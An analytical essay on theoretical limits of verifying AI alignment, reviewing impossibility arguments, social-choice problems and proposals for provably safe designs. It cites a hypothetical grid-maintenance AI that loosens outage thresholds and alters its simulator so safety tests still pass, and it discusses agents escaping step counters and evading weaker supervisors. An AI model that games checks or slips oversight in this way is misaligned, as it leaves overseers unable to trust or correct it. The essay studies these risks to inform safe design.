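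Gödel's theorem is more troublesome because it concerns individual programs. In any given system of axioms, some safe programs cannot be proved safe. But a developer chooses which program to build, so the lack of a proof is a problem for her only if she has a strong reason to want that particular program. She might have such a reason if Alfonseca and his co-authors' assumption is true. A machine that runs any program its user supplies is a single, fixed program, but no algorithm can tell for every input whether it will do harm. To get a proof, she would have to change the machine, for example by letting the user's program calculate freely but not access any records. She could then prove the records safe whatever the user supplied, but the machine could not help users with their records.

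The pessimists have a stronger case when the machine was not designed so that its alignment could be proved. Developers of today's most capable models train a network with billions of adjustable numbers instead of writing out the behaviour they want, and only afterwards ask whether it is safe. No theorem rules out a proof about that particular network, but there may not be a proof short enough for anyone to find. A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove, and it may be impossible to state human values that precisely.

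### What a verifier has to give up

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, describes the choice more usefully than the title suggests. A verifier is complete if it approves every aligned system, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable all at once, but that it can have any two:

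| What the verifier gives up | Example | The price |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers for small networks | In the worst case, running time grows exponentially with the size of the network |
| Completeness | Methods that compute safe bounds on a network's output | They certify a limited range of inputs and reject some safe systems |
| Soundness | A pass mark on a test, or simply approving everything | Some misaligned systems pass |

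Agarwal places the usual training and evaluation methods in the last row. A developer who wants a guarantee has to choose another row, and completeness seems the easiest property to give up, since nobody needs to approve every possible aligned system.

Part of the argument is weaker than it appears. Agarwal considers a machine that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The machine counts as aligned if $\theta \le 0.05$. Machines with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those two numbers, so a tester who never tries an input in that range cannot tell them apart. Any $n$ tests leave at least one gap of width $1/(n+1)$ or more. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned falls in the middle of that gap, a sound tester has to reject every machine whose threshold lies in the aligned half, a range at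 least $1/(2(n+1))$ wide, or 0.05 with nine evenly spaced tests.

This is a good argument against relying on tests. But someone who can read the machine's code can look up $\theta$ and compare it with 0.05, which is sound, complete and very fast. The argument therefore applies only to people who see just the outputs, although Agarwal presents it as a limit on all verifiers. The overall claim still holds because it also follows from a separate result about networks built from simple units called ReLUs. Checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to check.

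Agarwal also trained a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, and tried to certify that its output stays at or above 0.5 throughout a square of inputs. The verifier calculated a lower bound on the network's output for a whole box of inputs at once. It certified boxes covering up to 49% of the square but could not reach a verdict on those covering 64% or more. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of points, so the property may be false in part of the square. If so, no sound verifier could have certified the whole square.

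The lack of soundness has practical consequences. In an unreviewed preprint, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that training which only makes unwanted outputs less likely leaves them possible. They also found that heavier filtering reduced the rate of harmful outputs but never to zero, although they identified harm by keywords.

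### Real computers are finite

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with $n$ bits of memory, no outside input and no randomness has at most $2^n$ states, and if it ever returns to an earlier state it will loop forever. In principle, then, running it for $2^n$ steps shows whether it stops. Agarwal accepts that deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite numerical precision, fall outside the strict scope of Rice's theorem for this reason.

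Checking a finite machine can still be impractical, because a machine with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ possible states. With only 300 bits, that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the unreviewed preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (June 2026), Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, where a perfect move always exists but there are far too many positions to search. He shows that checking one fixed finite system can be intractable in the worst case, but says this does not make every specification intractable.

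Gumbau Mezquita then argues that finiteness does not remove the impossibility. He relies on a theorem that the Soviet mathematician Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. If a computer's run stops, a finite grid can record what is in each memory cell at each step. For any program $P$, one can write a logical sentence that is true of a grid exactly when the grid records a complete run of $P$, from start to stop. The sentence is therefore true of some finite grid if and only if $P$ stops. An algorithm that could tell, for every sentence, whether it is false of all finite grids would thus solve the halting problem. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, there can be no general method for certifying safety across all finite hardware configurations.

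The theorem is correct, but its result still depends on the word "all". A developer has one computer, or perhaps a thousand models of computer, and the theorem does not rule out checking a finite number of cases in principle. She may not even need to check them one by one. Programmers can prove that a sorting routine works for lists of every finite length, even though no algorithm could decide all statements of that general form. Gumbau Mezquita concedes in a corollary that exhaustive search can decide the safety of any specific, fixed finite structure, but he replies that a general machine will not stay fixed.

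### Machines that rewrite themselves

He represents self-modification by a rule, $\Phi$, that turns each program into its successor. Under his assumptions, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same status, safe or unsafe. To prove this, he treats having the same status as a property of what a program does. Some programs have this property and others lack it, so Rice's theorem applies.

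The theorem assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe, which is odd for many kinds of safety. More importantly, it assumes that $\Phi$ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it covers only rules of self-modification that already break safety somewhere. A machine could instead replace itself only after a checker has confirmed a proof that the successor is safe, and otherwise stay as it is. If the checker's axioms are sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one, and the theorem does not apply. The soundness of the axioms would have to be a stated assumption, because Löb's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy include in their survey, implies that a consistent system cannot in general prove its own soundness. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that his theorem fails for a machine limited to a small, fixed set of permitted changes, though he points out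 that this limit reduces its capacity for self-improvement.

He also draws the stronger conclusion that even when people know the present version is safe, no algorithm can tell whether the next version will be, so only a machine that has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This does not follow from his theorem, and the example he uses to illustrate the theorem is a counterexample. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers at most the input 0. It can be very hard to tell whether the present program answers every input, but if someone already knows that it does, they can easily tell that its successor is unsafe, because the successor always is.

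His conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose the successor gives no answers until it has found an input to which the old program answers "yes". Even if people know that the old program answers every input, no algorithm can tell in general whether it ever answers "yes". Some kinds of self-modification therefore cannot, in general, be checked in advance, and a developer who wants a guarantee has a good reason to avoid them. The theorem does not address the much harder question of whether she could avoid them and still build something competitive.

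Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second machine supervise the first. If the supervisor is weaker than the first machine, it will see only part of that machine's behaviour, and the rest can change for the worse unnoticed. If the supervisor is strong enough to follow everything, it is itself a general machine that rewrites itself, so it needs its own supervisor. However long the chain, the machine at the top has no supervisor. He applies this argument to several proposals for using AI systems to help supervise capable ones, such as having two systems debate each other.

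This is a fair warning against trusting a supervisor because it is clever, but checking a proof takes much less ability than finding one. Most people would struggle to find the factors of 8,633, but a schoolchild can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A supervisor that only checked proofs could be a short program that never rewrites itself, so people would need to verify it only once. It would also avoid the blind spot, because Gumbau Mezquita's weak supervisor watches what a machine does on a limited set of inputs, while a proof based on the machine's code can cover all of them. However, the supervised machine would have to produce the proofs and forgo any safe action for which it could not find one.

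### Unpredictable machines and misaligned ones

Hernández-Espinosa and his co-authors go further than the other pessimists and hold that misalignment itself is inevitable. Their proof concerns an AI agent that runs an arbitrary computation internally. The agent's outputs settle if the computation finishes and keep changing if it does not. No general method can determine whether the outputs will settle, since such a method would solve the halting problem. They infer that the behaviour of AI models is "ultimately unpredictable, irreducible, and uncontrollable", and that, by the same proof, steering the models is impossible.

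*Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), a preprint of the paper, gives a fuller version of a second argument for this conclusion. A general machine will come across statements it can neither prove nor disprove. It will then have to rely on rules of thumb or outside information, which may lead to unpredictable results. Any further system people add to constrain the machine will be incomplete too, so no finite hierarchy of controls makes the machine fully predictable.

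Both arguments move from claims about prediction to claims about control without justifying the step. The loan machine runs an obscure calculation, followed by a final instruction that enforces the 30% rule. If the calculation is arbitrary, nobody can say in general what the machine will decide, or whether it will ever decide, but it will certainly never break the rule. People can also steer an agent whose behaviour they cannot predict. In the example from the proof, they could stop the inner computation after an hour and fix the output. Conversely, a program that moves customers' savings to its owner's account every midnight is perfectly predictable but badly misaligned. Brcic and Yampolskiy raise a related question about Yampolskiy's own result on unpredictability, asking how much predictability, short of perfection, is enough.

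Rice's theorem also cannot show that misalignment is inevitable. It applies only to non-trivial properties, which some programs have and others lack. If every general machine were misaligned, checking general machines for alignment would be easy, because the answer would always be "misaligned". A proof that nobody can reliably pick out the aligned machines therefore cannot also prove that there are none. Gumbau Mezquita is more careful, and says that his results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

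Hernández-Espinosa and his colleagues think perfect alignment is unattainable, so they propose managing misalignment instead. Society would keep a varied population of AI agents whose goals overlap only partly, so that no single agent could dominate. People would side with the agents most aligned with human interests. The researchers do not expect machines to turn hostile on their own, and regard human misuse as the main risk.

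The researchers staged ten ethical debates in two settings to see how agents with different outlooks behave together, and analysed 1,029 comments. One setting used proprietary models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a human expert who tried to provoke them. The other used open models, two of which (Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama) were instructed to be contrary or subversive. The provocateurs intervened at set points, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. To detect changes of opinion, the researchers combined measures of each comment's meaning, emotional tone and complexity. The proprietary models rarely shifted and kept to a narrow range of ideas. The open models shifted often, and their comments spread over more than twelve clusters of meaning.

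The experiment shows that some chatbots are easier to sway than others, but not why. The two settings had different models and different provocateurs, so the results cannot separate the effect of open models from that of AI provocateurs. The measures track changes in what the agents wrote, and an agent that is easy to talk out of a harmful view may be just as easy to talk into one. The experiment could not test whether diversity prevents domination, because no agent could gain power over another.

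The proposal also rests on a calculation that may not be the relevant one. According to the supplement, if the agents' objectives are unrelated, the probability that all of them behave harmfully falls exponentially as their number grows. With five independent agents that each have a 10% chance of turning harmful, the chance that all of them do is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one does is about 41%, and one may be enough if the others cannot stop it. Independence is also doubtful, since developers train many models on similar data with similar methods. If the undecidability argument ruled out control of one agent, it would also rule out any assurance that the population stays in balance, because the argument would apply to the whole population too.

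Diversity might still reduce risk, as it does in farming or finance, and a society without proofs of alignment may want several imperfect safeguards. But people who hope to side with the agents most aligned with human interests need to be able to say what those interests include in order to identify those agents.

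## The view that human values cannot be specified well enough

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Even if the loan machine is proved to follow its 30% rule, it may still steer desperate people towards bad loans within that limit. Several researchers doubt that anyone can state human values fully enough for a guarantee of value alignment. People disagree about what matters, forget to mention things, and change their minds, sometimes because a machine has influenced them.

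### When people disagree

Suppose a town owns a bank, and three residents have to decide what its loan machine should prioritize: new businesses, first homes, or debt relief.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Businesses | Homes | Relief |
| Ben | Homes | Relief | Businesses |
| Carla | Relief | Businesses | Homes |

Ann and Carla prefer businesses to homes, Ann and Ben prefer homes to relief, and Ben and Carla prefer relief to businesses. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each resident's own preferences are consistent. Whatever the machine puts first, two of the three residents would rather have something else.

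The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a cleverer voting rule would not fully solve the problem. He considered rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

- The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the voters' rankings are.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
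- No single voter always gets her way regardless of the others.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for instance, fails the first in cases like that of Ann, Ben and Carla. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions a similar theorem for rules that only pick a winner, and a large literature on what becomes possible when one of the conditions is weakened.

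Arrow's theorem may not be the main obstacle for machines. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that the theorem assumes nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. If the machine learned that Ann cares a great deal about new businesses while the others hardly mind, it could add up the strengths and break the circle. Someone would still have to decide how much of Ben's annoyance equals Ann's disappointment, and people may disagree about that too.

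Developers already face a version of this problem when they train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats such training as an election in which the machine has only a random sample of people's opinions on a random sample of issues. When every issue is a yes-or-no question, Qiu proves that a form of majority vote on the sample comes close to maximising agreement in the whole population. The sample must be larger if the machine can choose from more varied policies. When issues have three or more possible outcomes, Qiu proves an impossibility theorem like Arrow's and attributes the impossibility to cycles.

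The result for yes-or-no questions is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine that maximises agreement can still overrule a majority on one of them. The residents' problem consists of three yes-or-no questions, one for each pair of options. If the machine ranks businesses first, homes second and relief third, two thirds of the residents agree with it on two of the questions and one third on the other, an average of 56%. No consistent ranking does better, but two others do equally well, so maximising agreement does not determine which of the three the machine should choose.

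Even one person may hold principles that cannot all be true. Eckersley takes an example from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who studies how to compare populations of different sizes. With made-up numbers for how well people's lives go, it runs like this:

1. Start with a million people whose lives are excellent, at level 100. Raise them all to 101 and add a vast number of people whose lives are just worth living, at level 1. This doesn't make the world worse.
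2. Level everybody at 2. If the newcomers are numerous enough, this equal world is at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Raise everybody to 3, which is clearly better.
4. But the original million, with their excellent lives, are at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the final world is better than the original one, and the fourth implies that it is not. Any complete ranking of possible worlds must therefore violate at least one of these principles. Eckersley argues that a machine cannot avoid this conflict by learning from human judgements, because people's answers to a series of comparisons will contain it too.

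He proposes that machines be uncertain about which outcome is better, and calculates how uncertain they must be. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the probabilities the machine assigns to breaking each one must add up to at least 100%, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. In general, for a cycle of $n$ steps, the machine must assign a probability of at least $1/n$ to breaking at least one of the steps.

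This is a sound argument against writing down a complete ranking that satisfies every principle. But some philosophers reject one of the principles and accept that enough barely good lives would be better than a million excellent ones. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into a machine while people have reached no consensus. That is an objection to choosing a specification, but it doesn't prove that none exists. A specification can also leave most worlds unranked. The loan machine, for example, never has to choose between populations of different sizes.

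### The goods an objective leaves out

If Ann, Ben and Carla agreed, they would still have to write down what they had agreed on. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, observes that someone buying an ordinary product may care about its price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and effect on the environment, and can keep adding criteria indefinitely. Even with a list of 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how elegant the product is or how much safety to give up for more elegance. People are also unaware of most of the values they rely on. King Midas, for example, wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and did not think to make an exception for food.

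Employers can't specify everything they want in a contract either. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws on economists' work on this problem and argues that gaps in a machine's objective are fundamental, not merely the result of poor engineering. Incomplete contracts can still work between people because they fill the gaps with the norms of their community. A clerk who earns a bonus for every loan knows that she must not forge a customer's signature, even if her contract doesn't mention forgery.

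*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what a machine does if it lacks such norms. In the model, people care about several goods, but the machine's objective is a proxy that includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, more of one good eventually requires less of another.

Two goods are enough to see the effect. Suppose the town's bank has 100 staff hours a week, and divides them between making loans ($x$ hours) and helping borrowers in trouble ($y$ hours). The first few hours of either do the most good, so the value to the town is

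$$U = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}, \qquad x + y \le 100.$$

The bank starts with 20 hours on loans and hands the schedule to a machine whose objective is to maximise $x$.

| Hours on loans (the machine's objective) | Hours on help | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The machine does some good at first, because the bank was spending too little time on loans, and it would look like a success in the first few weeks. But nothing in its objective makes it stop at 50, so it continues until no borrower can get help.

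Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this holds generally. If the machine's optimisation settles down, every good that its objective omits falls to its lowest possible level. They also give conditions under which the overall result gets worse without limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted good must be able to fall far enough to cause such a loss. In the bank's case the loss is limited, because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on help.

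The model assumes that an objective either includes a good or ignores it, but a developer might include every good and weigh them wrongly. The philosopher Sven Neth, among others, has questioned this assumption, and Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) drop it in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They find that for any point where no good can increase without another decreasing, some wrong weighting can still lead an optimiser there. Suppose the objective of the bank's machine includes both goods but counts an hour of loans as worth three hours of help. The machine will spend all 100 hours on loans, just as it would if the objective left out help.

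Cross and colleagues also consider a developer who tests whether the machine's values match human ones in nearly every situation. They call a proxy catastrophic if a sufficiently powerful machine that optimises it would bring about the worst outcome by human standards. One of their examples is a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. It can send both trains straight on, turn either of them, or turn both and make them crash:

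| What the machine does | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine agrees with people about three of the four outcomes, but it prefers the crash. In a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, a single mistaken value is enough for a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible states of the world form a continuum, catastrophic proxies exist however strict the test is. They construct one by adding a spike to the human values at the worst outcome. The spike can be so narrow that random sampling almost never hits it, but a powerful optimiser will find it.

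These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike is not particularly natural, and that estimating its probability would require a theory of which proxies training favours. Their result is therefore a strong objection to treating average agreement as a guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often things would go wrong. In their railway example, a simple rule that the two switches must never turn at once would prevent the crash without any further knowledge of human values.

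### How much a designer would have to say

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a bolder claim. Under certain conditions, they argue, nearly any objective will lead a sufficiently capable machine to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Their main assumptions are:

- The designer fixes a proxy before the machine learns about its environment.
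- The proxy rewards outcomes, whatever means the machine uses to reach them.
- The machine knows its environment well enough to find the best strategy for the proxy.
- How good an outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other outcome is, or about which outcomes the machine can reach.

One definition of catastrophe uses a machine that knows nothing as the point of comparison. In this model, the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot that moves its joints at random will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A supremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into one that people could not live in.

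The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let $q$ be the share of outcomes that are safe, $p$ the probability that the machine can reach any particular outcome, and $v$ the probability of a safe result that the designer demands, where $v$ is greater than $q$. The number of bits must then be at least

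$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2 \frac{1-v}{1-q}\right].$$

The term in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to specify one. The factor $1/p$ arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the machine will be able to reach, so she has to supply fallbacks. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, she needs roughly a million fallbacks.

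Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the machine loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who foresaw these tricks could forbid both, but there may be too many others to list. Marklund and colleagues suggest that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, and that a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

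That estimate is doubtful. In their formula, the information needed to identify a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long a full description of one would be. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, and the designer requires a safe result at least half the time. The designer then needs at least about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Collecting that much would take a great many questionnaires, but it is much less than the text developers use to train language models. Half a gigabyte might not be enough, since the formula gives only a minimum, but nobody has measured the quantities that would show whether the actual requirement is impractical.

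The assumption that outcomes are unrelated is also severe, because it means that a machine that learns one blackout is bad has learned nothing about the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, but Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of fallbacks may remain just as large if similar outcomes tend to be reachable under the same conditions. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. They also note that developers often stop training a model before they release it, and that such a model does not explicitly optimise an objective while people use it. Whether it behaves as if it did is an open question.

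### When values change

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, adds that human values keep changing. Many views about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech that were widely held a few decades ago are now unacceptable to many people. AI systems may themselves contribute to such changes, an effect Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, people who talk to AI systems every day might gradually become more willing to let machines act on their own, which would change the standard by which they judge those machines.

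A specification could accommodate changing values by referring to whatever people want at the time, but the machine could then also succeed by changing what they want. If the town requires 90% of borrowers to be satisfied with their treatment, the machine can treat them better or persuade them to expect less, and persuasion may be easier. The town could avoid this by basing the specification only on today's values, but then the machine would also preserve today's mistakes. A machine that kept to the English law and opinion of 1863 would have refused to let most married women borrow in their own names. A compromise would allow only the changes that people make freely, but that requires defining manipulation, which may be as hard as listing the values it threatens.

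To make alignment testable, people have to settle the target beforehand rather than wait and judge a machine by its results. Großmann illustrates the problem with judging by results by imagining an AI system that invents the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000. Everyone at the time would have been pleased. If Transformers later caused terrible harm, judging by results would make the system misaligned in retrospect, even though it had done exactly what people wanted.

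Some political philosophers propose agreeing on a procedure instead of a list of values. Großmann discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling to align AI with principles that come out of a fair process, and replies that someone must then define a fair process. That is true, but it may be easier than agreeing on values, since people who disagree about nearly everything else often accept the same courts and elections.

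The paper's title makes two further claims, "not solvable" and "not sufficient". The first means that nobody can generally guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, even with a fixed target. Großmann's argument for this relies partly on worst-case results like those of Alfonseca and Agarwal, and he accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives in restricted settings. The second means that machines that behave well individually may do harm together. In one cited experiment, teams of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that none of the experiments on groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The experiments are therefore evidence only that ordinary safety training may not carry over from one machine to many.

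### What people can guarantee without a full specification

Perhaps nobody has to write human values down. Heylighen lists many difficulties, but thinks that language models absorb values from human writing. A chatbot that manages a bank's lending has been trained on text about forgery, and probably doesn't need a rule against it. The story of King Midas is therefore a poor guide to how such a machine would behave. Absorbed values still don't provide a guarantee, because nobody can extract from the model a statement to prove. A developer who used the model's judgement as the objective for a more powerful machine would also have no proof that this objective was free of narrow spikes.

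A less ambitious developer can aim for intent alignment, which means building a machine that tries to do what its user wants. She then doesn't have to settle what humanity wants, but she still has to define "trying", and she gives up any assurance about how the machine will affect people other than the user.

Proving that a machine will obey a few agreed prohibitions is more promising. Ann, Ben and Carla rank the bank's priorities differently, but all of them would forbid the machine to forge signatures or delete records. The guarantee would then cover only the prohibited acts. Großmann gives the example of a model that is writing a secure chat program and is forbidden to attack any software. It notices a previously unknown flaw in a widely used library and works around it, but the odd workaround shows attackers where to look. The model has obeyed the rule, but the harm the rule was meant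 to prevent may still happen. A broader rule against causing harm would cover this case but bring back the problem of defining harm.

People can also keep correcting the machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works under certain conditions. In the bank example, with 20 hours on loans and 80 on help, an extra hour of loans does twice as much good as an extra hour of help, so the owner is right to reward loans. At 50 hours each, an extra hour of either does equal good, and she should switch the machine off. She can do this without a complete objective as long as she correctly judges which good matters most at the moment.

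The guarantee depends on the machine not wasting resources. Without that condition, it might ruin borrowers to gain one extra minute of lending, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The machine must also work slowly enough for her to react, as Wiener's factory owner could not, and must not interfere with her attempts to correct it. Some designs, such as assistance games, are meant to make a machine accept correction by keeping it uncertain about what people want. Eckersley conjectures without proof that powerful machines with uncertain objectives would not disempower people unless those people threatened a wide range of objectives.

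The remaining option is to limit how hard the machine pursues its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a machine does no damage if it leaves every good its objective omits unchanged. But it would need to know what those goods are, and it could do nothing in a bank where all 100 hours are already in use. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers, which choose at random from among the better actions instead of always taking the best. Developers already use milder limits when they stop training early or keep a model close to an earlier version of itself.

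Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting optimisation can make even a poor proxy useful. However little information the designer provides, some proxy, optimised to some degree, does better than acting in ignorance, as long as chance alone would make some ignorant strategies better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The designer can't learn from the theorem which proxy to use or where to set the limit. If she sets it too low, she gives up much of what a capable machine could do for her, and a competitor may set it higher.

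## The view that guarantees can be built into restricted designs

Rice's theorem still leaves a developer free to choose which program to build. Several researchers therefore argue that she should start from the property she wants to prove and accept only designs that allow that proof, even if the machine can then do less. Bridge-building went through a similar change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

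A proof covers situations the developer never thought to test, including any that a smarter, hostile machine might look for. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, therefore call proof humanity's most powerful tool for controlling generally intelligent machines. They argue that no amount of intelligence would let a machine prove a false statement in mathematics, or do something that a proof has ruled out.

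### Machines made from proven parts

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) gives the simplest version of the idea. A developer starts with a few components and a few ways of joining them, then proves that each component has some property and that joining components preserves it. All of the infinitely many machines that can be built this way then have the property. Halting is an easy example. One layer of a neural network finishes after a fixed number of additions and multiplications, so a stack of fifty layers also finishes, whatever values training gives its weights.

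If a machine always finishes, the developer can attach a filter. A second program, the judge, inspects each output. If the judge rejects it, the machine gives a stock reply that the judge accepts. The loan machine's last instruction, which refuses any loan above the 30% limit, is such a filter, with "refused" as its stock reply.

This is harder for an AI agent that runs in a loop, acting and looking at the result until it decides that it has finished. Each step halts, but the loop may run forever, in which case a judge waiting for the agent's final answer would never see one. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. They want few enough possible final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to examine each one. The agent could alter its own network as it runs, provided that it did so predictably and still reached a final state.

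Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting falls far short of alignment. A program that deletes the bank's records and then stops has met the requirement. If a machine is guaranteed to halt, a computer could in principle determine its other properties, though perhaps far too slowly to be useful. An agent might also start a second program before its counter runs out, so the limit has to cover everything the agent starts. Melo and colleagues also assume that somebody has already written the judge, and they call writing it the main practical difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time would miss harm that accumulates. For example, ten thousand loans might each satisfy the 30% rule but together leave the bank with no cash.

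### Proofs about consequences

To prove that the bank won't run out of cash, a developer needs the three parts of what Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. A world model describes how withdrawals and repayments affect the bank's cash. A safety specification states what is acceptable, such as cash never falling below £1 million. A verifier must show that the lending machine meets the specification in the world the model describes.

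Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no model, only the assumptions contained in the training data. Level 1 is a simulator whose workings nobody can inspect, and level 3 is a model of causes and effects that human experts have fully audited. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is faithful to the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model because the specification holds in every possible world. A proof that a risk score never falls when a risk factor rises belongs at level 5, since it concerns only the calculation's inputs and outputs.

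Depositors are harder to model than numbers because nobody can say exactly when they will want their money. The proposal is for the world model to include a range of things people might do, rather than a single prediction, and for the verifier to show that the specification holds for all of them. Suppose the bank has £100 million of deposits and assumes that customers will withdraw at most £20 million before it can raise more cash. Under that assumption, if the machine always keeps £21 million in the vault, the £1 million floor is safe whichever customers turn up, but the bank can't lend that £21 million.

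A safety specification, unlike an objective to be maximised, can also be fully satisfied, which helps with the goods a designer forgets to mention. A machine that maximises lending always has a reason to make one more loan, but a machine that must keep £1 million in cash has no reason to hold more once it has met the requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on specifications of this kind for that reason. Such a specification still doesn't protect the forgotten goods, because the bank could keep plenty of cash by refusing to help any borrower in trouble.

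A specification may be easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody can define precisely which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian, but a designer can state that a car must not hit one.

Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Most levels are increasingly thorough tests, some of which would cover every case if they ran for ever. They count a guarantee as strong from level 8, where the developer can calculate how much a finite search has left uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for a person to read. They suggest that AI systems could do most of the proving. One such system would interact only with a program that checks proofs, and would learn only from mathematics and computer science, so that it knew little about the world it might otherwise try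 to influence.

Nobody needs to understand how the machine works internally, because the guarantee depends on the proof and not on how the machine was trained. In one design for a self-driving car, monitors check during the journey whether the assumptions of the world model still hold. If the assumptions fail, a simpler backup controller with a smaller specification takes over. The bank could similarly stop all new lending once withdrawals passed £15 million. This improves on a proof that stops applying without anyone noticing, but the fallback must itself be safe, and the warning must come early enough to use it.

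### Hardware that demands a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the scheme to society's physical equipment. Programs would carry machine-checkable proofs that they meet a specification, an idea the computer scientist George Necula introduced in 1998 as proof-carrying code. Chips would not run any program without such a proof. Drones, laboratories and chip factories would have "provable contracts", secure hardware that checks each action against a rule before allowing it. A terrorist who wanted to release an artificial virus would then be blocked at every stage, by the AI that designs molecules, the data centre that runs it, the DNA synthesiser and the drone.

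The scheme would address self-modification through "meta-contracts", which govern how anyone, including the machine, may create or change other contracts, perhaps by a vote. If meta-contracts required every successor to come with a proof, Gumbau Mezquita's theorem would not apply, but the machine would improve itself more slowly.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the most powerful programs would generally be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would discover an algorithm, and a tool would then rewrite it as code. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a toy case in which a network learned to add and a tool extracted its algorithm as Python code. The researchers then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers, not only those in the training set. But medical advice,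 unlike addition, has no exact definition, and translating everything a capable network has learned into code might take a machine as capable as the one people were trying to make safe.

Critics object most strongly to the promises about the physical world. Mathematical proofs are about symbols, and someone has to establish that the symbols match the machine and its surroundings. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check part of the design of its landing computer for every permitted input. The proof didn't cover the parachute, the engines or the Martian weather.

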